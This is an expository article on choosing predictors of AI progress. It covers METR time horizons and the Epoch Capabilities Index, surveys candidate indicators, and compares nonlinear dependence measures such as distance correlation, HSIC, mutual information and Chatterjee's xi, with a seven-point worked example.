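# Choosing Predictors of AI Progress from Many Candidate Indicators

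## What is to be predicted, and which indicators are on offer?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Officials want such forecasts to time regulation and public investment, and AI safety researchers want them to decide what to work on first. Some forecasters ask experts for a date or a probability. Others extrapolate from data recorded over several years, such as the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, patents or company revenue. Thousands of such data series exist, but a forecast can make good use of only a handful.

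In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call what a forecaster wants to know the "target" and a variable whose trend bears on it an "indicator". Their example of a successful forecast comes from a 1995 textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly picked 1997 as the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov. General AI capability is harder to forecast because, unlike in chess, the target is disputed, there are only a few years of data instead of thirty, and there are very many possible indicators.

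In symbols, let $Y$ be the target and let $X_1, \dots, X_p$ be the candidate indicators, where $p$ is their number. Let $n$ be the number of observations, that is, of cases for which the forecaster has values of both the target and the candidates. The forecaster wants a small set $S$ of candidates and a rule $f$ such that

$$\hat{Y}_{t+h} = f\big(Y_t,\ X_{j,t} \text{ for } j \text{ in } S\big)$$

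comes close to the true value of $Y$ at a time $h$ months ahead. The hat marks a forecast. If $n$ were much larger than $p$, an ordinary regression could weigh all the candidates at once. With $p$ larger than $n$ this breaks down, because a regression with as many free weights as observations can generally pass through every data point exactly, useful candidates or not, and a perfect fit of that kind carries no information about the next point.

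Candidate indicators far outnumber the AI models whose capabilities can be compared. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) uses a dataset of 24,453 AI indicators covering 227 countries from 1998 to 2025. Comparable measurements of capability exist for a few hundred AI models at most, and for far fewer on some measures.

### Two common targets

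The first usual target is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR begins with people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Then it lets the AI model try each task several times: six runs in the current procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and around eight in the procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to success and failure against the logarithm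 of task length. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $H$ is the 50% horizon, the task length $t$ at which the fraction equals one half, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $H / 4^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of $H$ if $\beta$ is 1 and a sixteenth of $H$ if $\beta$ is one half.

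The slope therefore matters a good deal, and it is hard to estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the logistic fit is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks. The fitted slope tends to be too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

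The scale uses the time a task takes a person as a measure of its difficulty, not of how long the model works. On tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than a person. Its success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because the horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 in the original paper, forecasters normally work with its logarithm.

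This target has several limits. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. It also estimates that the error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction, so a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best model means little. The suite is also running out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

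A critical post, *How to game the METR plot*, goes further and argues that the logistic assumption almost guarantees the straight line on a logarithmic chart, since a new model that solves one more task will land on the trend. This inference seems too strong to me.

The curve describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it doesn't constrain how far apart successive models are. The post's other point is stronger. METR tends to measure models that it expects to push the frontier, so the observations are a selected sample. METR also warns against reading its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

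The second common target is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, is informative only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near the top on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying model comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

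$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope for that benchmark. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before and runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score about 73% if the slope is 1. None of the three quantities can be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

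The equation determines only relative positions. Predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every slope is doubled and every capability and difficulty is halved. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty. One ECI point is therefore one twentieth of the distance between the two models, and a score of 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that 5 points appeared to correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. For narrower targets, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a variant that keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates capability for a single domain.

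Ho and colleagues tested how closely the two targets agree by fitting a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both values, then checking it on the rest. They report an $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, of 0.85. Using scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, instead of capability gave 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues caution that very high correlations come easily with so few points. They could not run the comparison for 20 of the 38 benchmarks because fewer than five models overlapped. These results compare capability and horizon for the same model, so they provide little evidence about forecasting.

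Predicting the ECI from benchmark scores can be misleading. The ECI is calculated from those scores, so part of any strong relation between them comes from the calculation itself.

Forecasters can also predict either target without indicators, by extrapolating its past trend. Ho and colleagues extended the ECI's trend, 0.55 units a year on their original scale, to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. An indicator is useful only if it predicts better than such an extrapolation.

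### The candidates

Two publications cover much of the range of candidate indicators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review, written for the US policy research organisation RAND, of forecasting methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over the work of AI research.

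| Kind | Example | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and spending | Cost of a frontier training run, 100 million to 1 billion US dollars (Sarma and colleagues) | Per model, where the developer discloses enough for an estimate |
| Research staff and output | Patent publications by country (Hung) | Yearly |
| Benchmark scores | GPQA Diamond (Ho and colleagues) | Per model, until scores reach the ceiling |
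| Efficiency and price | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score (Chan and colleagues) | Yearly |
| Use and revenue | Share of developers who use AI tools daily, 47% in a 2025 survey (Chan and colleagues) | Yearly for surveys, quarterly for listed companies' accounts |
| Expert forecasts | Median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, 2047 in a 2023 survey (Sarma and colleagues) | Irregular for surveys, continuous for prediction markets |

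The limits in the last column are more serious than they might seem. A yearly series has only seven values for 2019 to 2025. The targets are published irregularly; METR's log shows no new time horizons in January 2026 and additions on three separate days in February. A commenter under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, which shortens the record further. The indicator and target values must also come from the same systems, but more than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues examined shared fewer than five models with METR's time-horizon data.

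A forecaster hopes to find a leading indicator among the candidates, one whose present value improves on predictions of the target made from the target's own past. Formally, $X$ leads $Y$ by $h$ months if the best forecast of $Y_{t+h}$ from $X_t$ and past values of $Y$ has a smaller expected error than the best forecast from past values of $Y$ alone. The comparison with the target's own past is essential because almost everything in the table has risen over the same years and would correlate with capability for that reason alone.

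The definition does not require $X$ to cause $Y$. A falling barometer is a good predictor of rain, though it doesn't cause it. Similarly, if an AI company stopped hiring junior research engineers, outsiders might learn something about what its unreleased models can already do, even though the hiring freeze made no model more capable. A cause can also fail to improve a forecast. Training compute plainly increases capability, but if compute grows steadily, the past trend of the target may already contain everything that compute could add to the forecast.

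Causation matters once people act on the forecast. A government that wants to slow or speed up progress needs to change a cause of progress, and an indicator can predict progress without causing it. Developers' actions matter too, because when they train towards a benchmark, its score can rise without the wider ability it used to accompany, and a previously reliable indicator then stops working.

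### How people choose indicators today

They mostly ask experts. For their 2020 agenda, for example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the results. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the second round, scoring research questions for importance and feasibility. The quality of different performance metrics and the validation of forecasts were among the highest priorities. The experts therefore called for an evaluation of the indicators but did not provide one through their ratings.

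Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, complained that projects which track AI progress collect many indicators without systematically trying to establish which ones matter more. They propose that experts draw a causal map. The experts first list milestones on the way to some event, such as machines that match humans at every task, and then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones that depend on it. Cremer and Whittlestone call the milestones that underpin many others "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air, and recommend monitoring these.

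The argument for the method is that abilities arrive in sequence, so one underlying advance can unlock many later ones. If this is right, experts can use the map to identify a warning sign before any data on it exist, which no statistical procedure can do. But the ranking depends entirely on the arrows. If an expert leaves out an alternative route to the event, some milestone will look indispensable, and the procedure includes no check that would reveal the mistake. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and present its two applications as illustrations.

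RAND's review comes closer to a league table. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws (regular relations between compute, data and performance) as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. A reader could easily take this as a ranking of predictors. A note beneath the table rules that out: the ratings concern how consistent and independent the signals are, and do not assess predictive accuracy for particular timelines. Even the independence is open to doubt. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, but Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. (Large language models did the primary drafting of the review,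 with human direction and fact-checking.)

The same review has a second list, which seems more useful for choosing indicators because it ties each one to a dispute it could help settle. For instance, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out bears on whether AI progress will speed up further progress, and productivity statistics bear on how quickly AI capabilities will change the economy. This is a sensible way to decide what to measure, but it doesn't show how much any of the measurements would improve a forecast.

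Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, including performance on research tasks, how researchers use their time, headcount and the share of spending that goes to compute, and discuss the feasibility and limitations of each. They regard capability tests as leading indicators of whether automation is possible, while headcount and spending reflect what companies have done. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend reading several together. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-written work are also rising. A statistician would call this an interaction, and a search that examines one candidate at a time can miss it. A more immediate obstacle is that several of the metrics have no historical data, because the surveys or time-tracking software needed to collect it have yet to be created.

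The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 that produced a similar list. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) marks the indicators that seem especially feasible to collect and those that seem especially valuable. Three are marked as both: the length of task that AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. Toner and colleagues also distinguish leading from trailing indicators. Benchmarks may lead because a capability has to exist before anyone adopts it. Employment may trail because a company could sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires. These arguments are plausible, but none includes an estimate of the lag.

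At the workshop, participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side sees a deep limitation, while the other sees a fault in the software around the model that it expects to disappear soon. An indicator cannot settle such a dispute unless both sides commit in advance to what they expect it to show.

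Hung needed a manageable set of the 24,453 indicators to test what language models know about AI governance in different countries. He first kept indicators that fitted one of eight themes, then those with verified values for at least ten countries in at least one of six chosen years. Finally, he used a simple numerical rule to remove indicators that largely repeated the information in another. He calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two indicators place the countries, and dropped one of the pair if it exceeded 0.90 in the 2022 data. This left eighteen indicators.

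The rule is transparent and repeatable, but its reach is narrower than the number of indicators suggests. Hung's follow-up check on whether the indicators it kept measured different things could use only the eight with data for enough countries in 2022. Two indicators can also rank countries almost identically in one year but change differently over time, which is what a forecaster cares about. The rule also doesn't use a prediction target. It can show that two indicators overlap, but both might be useless for prediction, or the small part in which they differ might be the part that predicts.

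Expert judgement is hard to replace at the start. Experts suggest indicators that nobody has measured yet, give reasons to expect a lead or a lag, and warn that a past relationship is about to break, for example because developers have begun to train on a test. But experts have not quantified, in any of these exercises, how much an indicator reduces forecast error or how often their favourites turn out to be worthless. Statistics can estimate both if there are outcomes to check against. Sarma and colleagues rightly point out that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence, because it has not arrived. The time horizon and the ECI are less ambitious targets, but new values for them keep appearing, so forecasts of them can be scored.

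## How is dependence measured when the relation is not a straight line?

The simplest way to judge a candidate indicator is to calculate its correlation with the target. Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points of a scatterplot follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, where the smallest value of each variable becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. Spearman's correlation is 1 whenever a higher value of one variable always goes with a higher value of the other, even if the relation is curved. Statisticians call a relation monotonic if it only rises or only falls.

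Many AI indicators probably have a curved relation with capability. Benchmark scores are the clearest case, because the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes them an S-shaped function of capability, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If a benchmark's slope is 1, the expected score rises from 5% for a model three units below the benchmark's difficulty to 95% for a model three units above it. Another three units of capability add less than 5 percentage points.

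Pearson's correlation understates a relation that levels off. Curvature alone does not reduce Spearman's correlation, but noise on the plateau does, because it puts models that all score around 98% in an almost random order, and no other measure of dependence can correct for that.

Correlation fails more seriously when a relation changes direction. Suppose capability grows by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty. The yearly gains in the score are then about 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Capability determines these gains exactly, yet both Pearson's and Spearman's correlation between capability and the gain are zero. Forecasters could encounter humps like this one because they have good reason to work with yearly changes, since the levels of almost all AI series rise together. Staff numbers might also rise and then fall if an AI company first hired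 more researchers as its models improved and later let the models take over some of their work.

### Four more general measures

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The benchmark gains show that variables can have zero correlation without being independent. Under mild conditions, a value of zero on any of the four measures below means the variables are independent, but only if it is the theoretical value that unlimited data would give. An estimate from a few dozen observations is hardly ever exactly zero.

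**Distance correlation.** Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proposed comparing the distances between observations. For every pair of observations $k$ and $l$, let $a_{kl} = |x_k - x_l|$ and $b_{kl} = |y_k - y_l|$. Subtracting from each $a_{kl}$ the mean of its row and the mean of its column in the table of distances, then adding the mean of the whole table, gives $A_{kl}$. The same steps turn $b_{kl}$ into $B_{kl}$. Then

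$$\mathcal{V}_n^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_n^2(x,y) = \frac{\mathcal{V}_n^2(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{V}_n^2(x,x)\,\mathcal{V}_n^2(y,y)}}$$

The first quantity is the squared distance covariance and the second is the squared distance correlation. If pairs that are unusually far apart in $x$ are also unusually far apart in $y$, most of the products are positive and both quantities are large. Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1. When $x$ and $y are each a single variable, the sample value reaches 1 only if the points lie on a straight line, so points that lie exactly on a curve give a value below 1.

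To show why zero means independence, Székely and colleagues start from characteristic functions, which are transforms that completely identify a probability distribution. Two variables are independent exactly when the characteristic function of the pair equals the product of the two separate ones. Distance covariance is a weighted total of the squared gap between the two sides of this equation, so it is zero only if the two sides are equal everywhere. For a sample, this total reduces exactly to the formula above.

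The definition contains one constant, the power to which the distances are raised, but users normally leave it at the standard value of 1. Székely and colleagues allow any power between 0 and 2. At 2, the measure for two single variables becomes the absolute value of Pearson's correlation and can no longer detect humps.

The scale of the data matters more in practice. Training compute spans several orders of magnitude, so on the raw scale a few of the largest training runs would determine nearly all the distances. In *Robust distance correlation for variable screening*, Ma, Ke and Ren (2022) point out that the sample distance correlation is not robust when extreme values are common, and they cap large differences before averaging them. Taking logarithms or ranks before computing the distances is a simpler remedy.

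**The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)** uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel assigns a similarity to each pair of observations. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is

$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i-x_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let $l_{ij}$ be the corresponding similarity in $y$. Centring both tables of similarities in the same way as the distances above gives $\tilde{k}_{ij}$ and $\tilde{l}_{ij}$, and HSIC is the average of their products:

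$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde{k}_{ij}\,\tilde{l}_{ij}$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the theoretical value is zero only when the variables are independent. The raw value has no fixed maximum, so it is hard to interpret unless one scales it as distance correlation scales distance covariance.

The user has to choose the kernel and its width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is tiny, every observation resembles only itself, and HSIC is nearly the same no matter how the $x$ and $y$ values are paired. If $\sigma$ is huge, HSIC becomes almost proportional to the square of the ordinary covariance and responds only to straight-line relations. A common default, the median distance between observations, avoids both extremes, but the relation may still vary on a finer or coarser scale than that.

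Replacing both kernels in the HSIC formula with the negative of the distance gives the squared distance covariance. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) credits Sejdinovic and colleagues with a general account of this equivalence. Because the two measures are so closely related, agreement between them on the same data is weak confirmation.

**Mutual information** compares the joint probability density $p(x,y)$ with the density that would hold under independence:

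$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

Mutual information is zero only if the joint density of the two variables equals the product of their separate densities everywhere, and it has no upper limit for continuous variables. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5 have a mutual information of 0.14 nats.

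The difficulty is that nobody knows the densities. The usual nearest-neighbour estimator, often called KSG after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, avoids estimating them directly. It begins by finding the distance from observation $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour on the scatterplot, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in $x$ and in $y$. Next it counts how many other observations are closer than this in $x$ alone, $n_{x,i}$, and how many in $y$ alone, $n_{y,i}$. The estimate is

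$$\hat{I} = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\psi(n_{x,i}+1)+\psi(n_{y,i}+1)\right]$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. In a strong relation, an observation's neighbours on the scatterplot are close in both variables, few other observations come equally close in only one, and the small counts produce a large estimate.

The user chooses $k$. A small value gives noisy estimates, and a large one blurs detail in the relation. With little data, this choice can largely determine the estimate. For the ranks of the seven observations in the example below, the estimate is 0.52 nats with one neighbour and 0.30 with two.

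**Chatterjee's xi** comes from Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*. It is the easiest of the four to calculate. One sorts the observations by $x$, writes down the rank of each $y$ value in that order, and adds up the sizes of the jumps between successive ranks. If $J$ is this sum and there are no ties,

$$\xi_n(x,y) = 1 - \frac{3J}{n^2-1}$$

If $y$ depends closely on $x$, observations with neighboring values of $x$ have similar values of $y$, so the jumps between them are small and xi is high. This holds whether the curve is rising or falling. The theoretical value is 0 only if $x$ and $y$ are independent, and 1 only if $y$ is an exact function of $x$.

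The theoretical version of xi explains these two extremes. Pick a level $t$ and ask whether $Y$ reaches it. The answer is uncertain, and knowing $X$ removes some of the uncertainty. Xi is the part of the variance that $X$ accounts for, taken over all levels $t$:

$$\xi(X,Y) = \frac{\int \text{Var}\big(P(Y\ge t \mid X)\big)\,d\mu(t)}{\int \text{Var}\big(1_{\{Y\ge t\}}\big)\,d\mu(t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of $Y$, and $1_{\{Y\ge t\}}$ is 1 if $Y$ is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* (2023) explains that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the probability in the numerator is the same for every $X$, so its variance is zero. If $Y$ is a function of $X$, the probability is always 0 or 1 and the numerator equals the denominator.

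Computing xi doesn't require choosing a kernel or a number of neighbours, but ties in $x$ have to be broken at random. Its value can change when $x$ and $y$ are swapped. Chatterjee intended this, because being able to predict $y$ from $x$ differs from being able to predict $x$ from $y$. A forecaster who wants to predict capability should therefore sort by the indicator and rank the capability values. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) gives an example in which xi is 1/24 in one direction and 1/6 in the other.

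Chatterjee found a much larger gap in Francis Galton's 1875 data on 700 pairs of mother and daughter sweet pea plants. The xi for predicting the diameter of the daughter's peas from the mother's is about 0.11, but in the other direction it is 0.92. Each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, and Chatterjee suspects a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. Similarly, if the compilers of an AI database filled gaps in one column with a formula based on another, xi could be close to 1 because of the formula rather than any real relation.

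Several popular measures reach their maximum too easily. Chatterjee drew 200 points from two round clusters, one at the lower left and one at the upper right of the plot. Within each cluster, $x$ carried no information about $y$. The maximal information coefficient, which is based on the highest mutual information found by laying grids over the plot, was still 1.00, while xi was 0.48. Older weak models and newer strong ones could easily form two such clusters. An indicator that only separated the generations would then receive the maximum score, although it could not rank the models within either.

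### From a number to a p-value

A squared distance correlation of 0.3 would be strong evidence with 200 observations and is no evidence at all with seven. To judge a value, one needs to know how large it tends to be when there is no relation. A permutation test finds out by shuffling the data:

1. Calculate the measure on the real data.
2. Shuffle the target's values among the observations, leaving the indicator's values where they are, and calculate the measure again.
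3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffles, $m$, whose value is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(m+1)/(B+1)$.

The added 1 counts the real ordering, which is also one of the possible orderings. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Spearman's correlation can be negative, so its two-sided test compares absolute values. For the other measures, only large values are evidence of dependence.

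The procedure works for any measure and requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Székely and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated datasets of 25 unrelated observations, each consisting of two groups of five variables. At a nominal error rate of 10%, the distance covariance test with 400 shuffles gave false alarms 10.4% of the time for normal data and 10.1% of the time for data with very extreme values. A classical likelihood ratio test gave false alarms 31% of the time for the data with extreme values.

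Xi also has a quick approximation. When the two variables are unrelated and the data have no ties, $\sqrt{n}\,\xi_n$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/5. Chatterjee's simulations suggest that this is roughly valid from about 20 observations.

A permutation test assumes that every ordering would be equally likely if there were no relation. Series that rise with time violate this assumption. A p-value also applies to one indicator chosen in advance, so a forecaster who tests hundreds needs a stricter standard.

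### A worked example with seven observations

Let $x$ run from −3 to 3 in steps of 1, and let $y = (x+0.1)^2$, a U-shaped curve without noise. The 0.1 is there only to prevent ties.

| $x$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 8.41 | 3.61 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 4.41 | 9.61 |
| Rank of $y$ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

For Spearman's correlation, one subtracts the ranks of $y$ from the ranks of $x$, which are 1 to 7. The squared differences are 25, 4, 1, 9, 4, 1 and 0, with a sum of 44, so the correlation is

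$$1 - \frac{6 \times 44}{7 \times 48} = 0.21$$

For xi, the jumps between successive ranks are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, with a sum of 11:

$$\xi_7 = 1 - \frac{3 \times 11}{48} = 0.31$$

This looks low for an exact function because xi cannot reach 1 in a finite sample. Even a perfect straight line has six jumps of 1, so the largest possible xi for seven observations is $1 - 18/48 = 0.625$. For $n$ observations, the maximum is $(n-2)/(n+1)$. When we sort by $y$ and rank $x$ instead, the values of $x$ alternate between the two arms of the U, so the jumps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and xi is −0.31.

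For distance correlation, the squared distance covariance of $x$ and $y$ is 1.30. The corresponding value is 2.29 for $x$ with itself and 7.77 for $y$ with itself, which gives

$$\mathcal{R}_7^2 = \frac{1.30}{\sqrt{2.29 \times 7.77}} = 0.31$$

The distance correlation is the square root, 0.55. Comparison with shuffled data suggests that this is not moderately strong, though a reader used to Pearson's correlation might call it that. Seven values have only 5,040 possible orders, so there is no need to sample the orders, and the average over all of them has a simple formula for each measure.

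| Measure | Value in the example | Average over all 5,040 orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.21 | 0 |
| Xi, $y$ from $x$ | 0.31 | 0 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.308 | 0.348 |
| HSIC on ranks, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.038 | 0.033 |

About 66% of the orderings have a Spearman correlation at least as far from zero as the real one, so Spearman's test does not detect the curve. The squared distance correlation is 0.308, below its average of 0.348 over the orderings. Its p-value must exceed 0.05, because if only 5% of the orderings reached 0.308, the average would be below 0.348 even if all of those had the maximum value of 1. HSIC, with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between ranks, is slightly above its average.

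Xi does best, with only 416 of the 5,040 orderings giving a value of 0.3125 or more, so its p-value is 0.083. Chatterjee's approximation gives a p-value of 0.096, which is fairly close given that a sample of seven is well below the recommended range.

Even xi therefore fails to reach the usual 5% level on a noiseless relation, although the curve is obvious in a plot of the seven points. This is because the tests have to allow for every possible pattern, not just a smooth U. With nine observations on the same curve, $x$ from −4 to 4, xi rises to 0.44 and the approximate p-value falls to about 0.02. Real indicators are noisy and would need considerably more observations.

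### The price of generality

The chance average of 0.348 reflects a wider bias. Over all orderings of a dataset, the squared distance covariance has an average equal to the mean distance in $x$ times the mean distance in $y$, divided by $n-1$. This average is always positive and shrinks only slowly as $n$ grows. If both variables are plain ranks, unrelated data have an average squared distance correlation of about 0.09 at 30 observations, or 0.29 unsquared.

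*Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes a correction by Székely and Rizzo. It changes the divisors used to centre the distances and leaves out each observation's distance from itself, so that the estimate of the squared distance covariance is right on average. The corrected estimate of the squared distance correlation can be negative, and in the seven-point example it is −0.18. Distance correlation also allows a forecaster to test a whole group of indicators at once, but this makes the bias in the uncorrected estimate worse. The uncorrected value approaches 1 as more unrelated variables are added to each of the two groups while the number of observations stays fixed.

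This bias could easily distort a ranking of AI indicators, because the indicators cover different numbers of models and the uncorrected distance correlation tends to be higher for those with the fewest observations. Xi has the opposite bias when relations are strong, because its ceiling is 0.73 for ten observations and 0.93 for forty. A simple correction is to divide xi by its ceiling, which gives exactly 0.5 in the example. *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* addresses this kind of small-sample bias. The division does not change the p-value, because it scales the observed and shuffled values by the same factor.

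Power, the probability that a test detects a relation that exists, is a harder problem. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) concludes that tests based on distance covariance are powerful for all types of dependence. The seven points are a small counterexample, and Chatterjee's simulations are a more systematic one. He compared xi with distance correlation, HSIC, the maximal information coefficient and another test, HHG. He used 100 observations and six kinds of relation, increased the noise in steps, and ran 500 simulations for each case. Xi was the most powerful for a W shape and a rapidly oscillating wave, and did reasonably well for a step function. It was inferior for a straight line, a circle and a relation in which only the spread of $y$ changes.

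A second comparison used real data on the activity of 4,381 yeast genes at 23 time points to find genes that oscillate with the cell cycle. Xi selected 586 genes, including 215 that none of the other tests selected. Chatterjee plotted some of these 215, and they oscillated clearly. He also plotted a random sample of genes that other tests had selected but xi had not. These showed slight upward or downward trends, or changes in spread.

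Xi passed over the slight trends, which suited a biologist looking for cycles, but a forecaster of AI progress has nearly the opposite interest. Capability is unlikely to rise and fall several times as an indicator increases, whereas a useful indicator might well have a gentle, noisy, monotonic relation to it. Chatterjee concedes that most relations in practice are smooth and that xi's weakness matters when the sample is small. AI data have both smooth relations and small samples. Xi's main compensating advantage is speed, which doesn't help here. It took 0.011 seconds for 10,000 observations against 89 seconds for distance correlation, but for 100 observations both finished in less than a hundredth of a second.

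A rough calculation shows that xi can easily miss a fairly strong relation in a small sample. With 30 observations, xi has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level. Two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.6 have a theoretical xi of only 0.21, so the test would miss the relation about half the time. Their theoretical Spearman correlation is 0.58, and a sample value of about 0.36 is enough for significance, so Spearman's test would find the relation in roughly nine samples out of ten.

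*On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) addresses this weakness. Comparing each observation with several neighbours to its right, instead of only the next one, can raise the power by averaging out some of the noise. The user then has to choose the number of neighbours, which makes xi less simple to use. This choice is difficult with 30 observations, because ten neighbours would already cover a third of the data.

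### When a plain rank correlation is the better choice

Guo, Dong and Quan (2026), in *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot*, use xi to first screen variables in insurance data. They argue that the traditional correlations are of limited practical value because real relations rarely have a simple linear or monotonic structure. This is hard to reconcile with Chatterjee's remark that most relations in practice are smooth and do not oscillate. Chatterjee's view seems closer to the truth for AI indicators, because benchmark scores with thresholds and plateaus are curved but still monotonic. Spearman's correlation is designed for such relations and does not give up power to detect them in order to detect W shapes and waves.

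Spearman's correlation also has a sign, which the four general measures lack. Most candidate indicators have an expected direction. For example, more training compute should go with more capability. If the correlation is clearly negative instead, the forecaster has reason to suspect an error in the data or a chance result. A distance correlation of 0.5 would not show whether the relation was positive or negative.

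The general measures are more useful as a second check, and comparing xi with Spearman's correlation can help show whether the relation changes direction. Ansari and Rockel (2026), in *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations*, prove that the theoretical xi never exceeds the absolute value of Spearman's correlation if higher values of $x$ consistently shift the whole distribution of $y$ in one direction. An xi above that absolute value therefore suggests a hump, a U or some other reversal. In the seven-point example, which is U-shaped, xi is 0.31 and Spearman's correlation is 0.21.

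The rule is less reliable in small samples, where both numbers are uncertain. Ansari and Rockel show that in theory Spearman's correlation can exceed xi by at most 0.4, when Spearman's correlation is 0.7 and xi is 0.3. But they also cite a constructed dataset of 100 observations with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 and a xi of 0.06.

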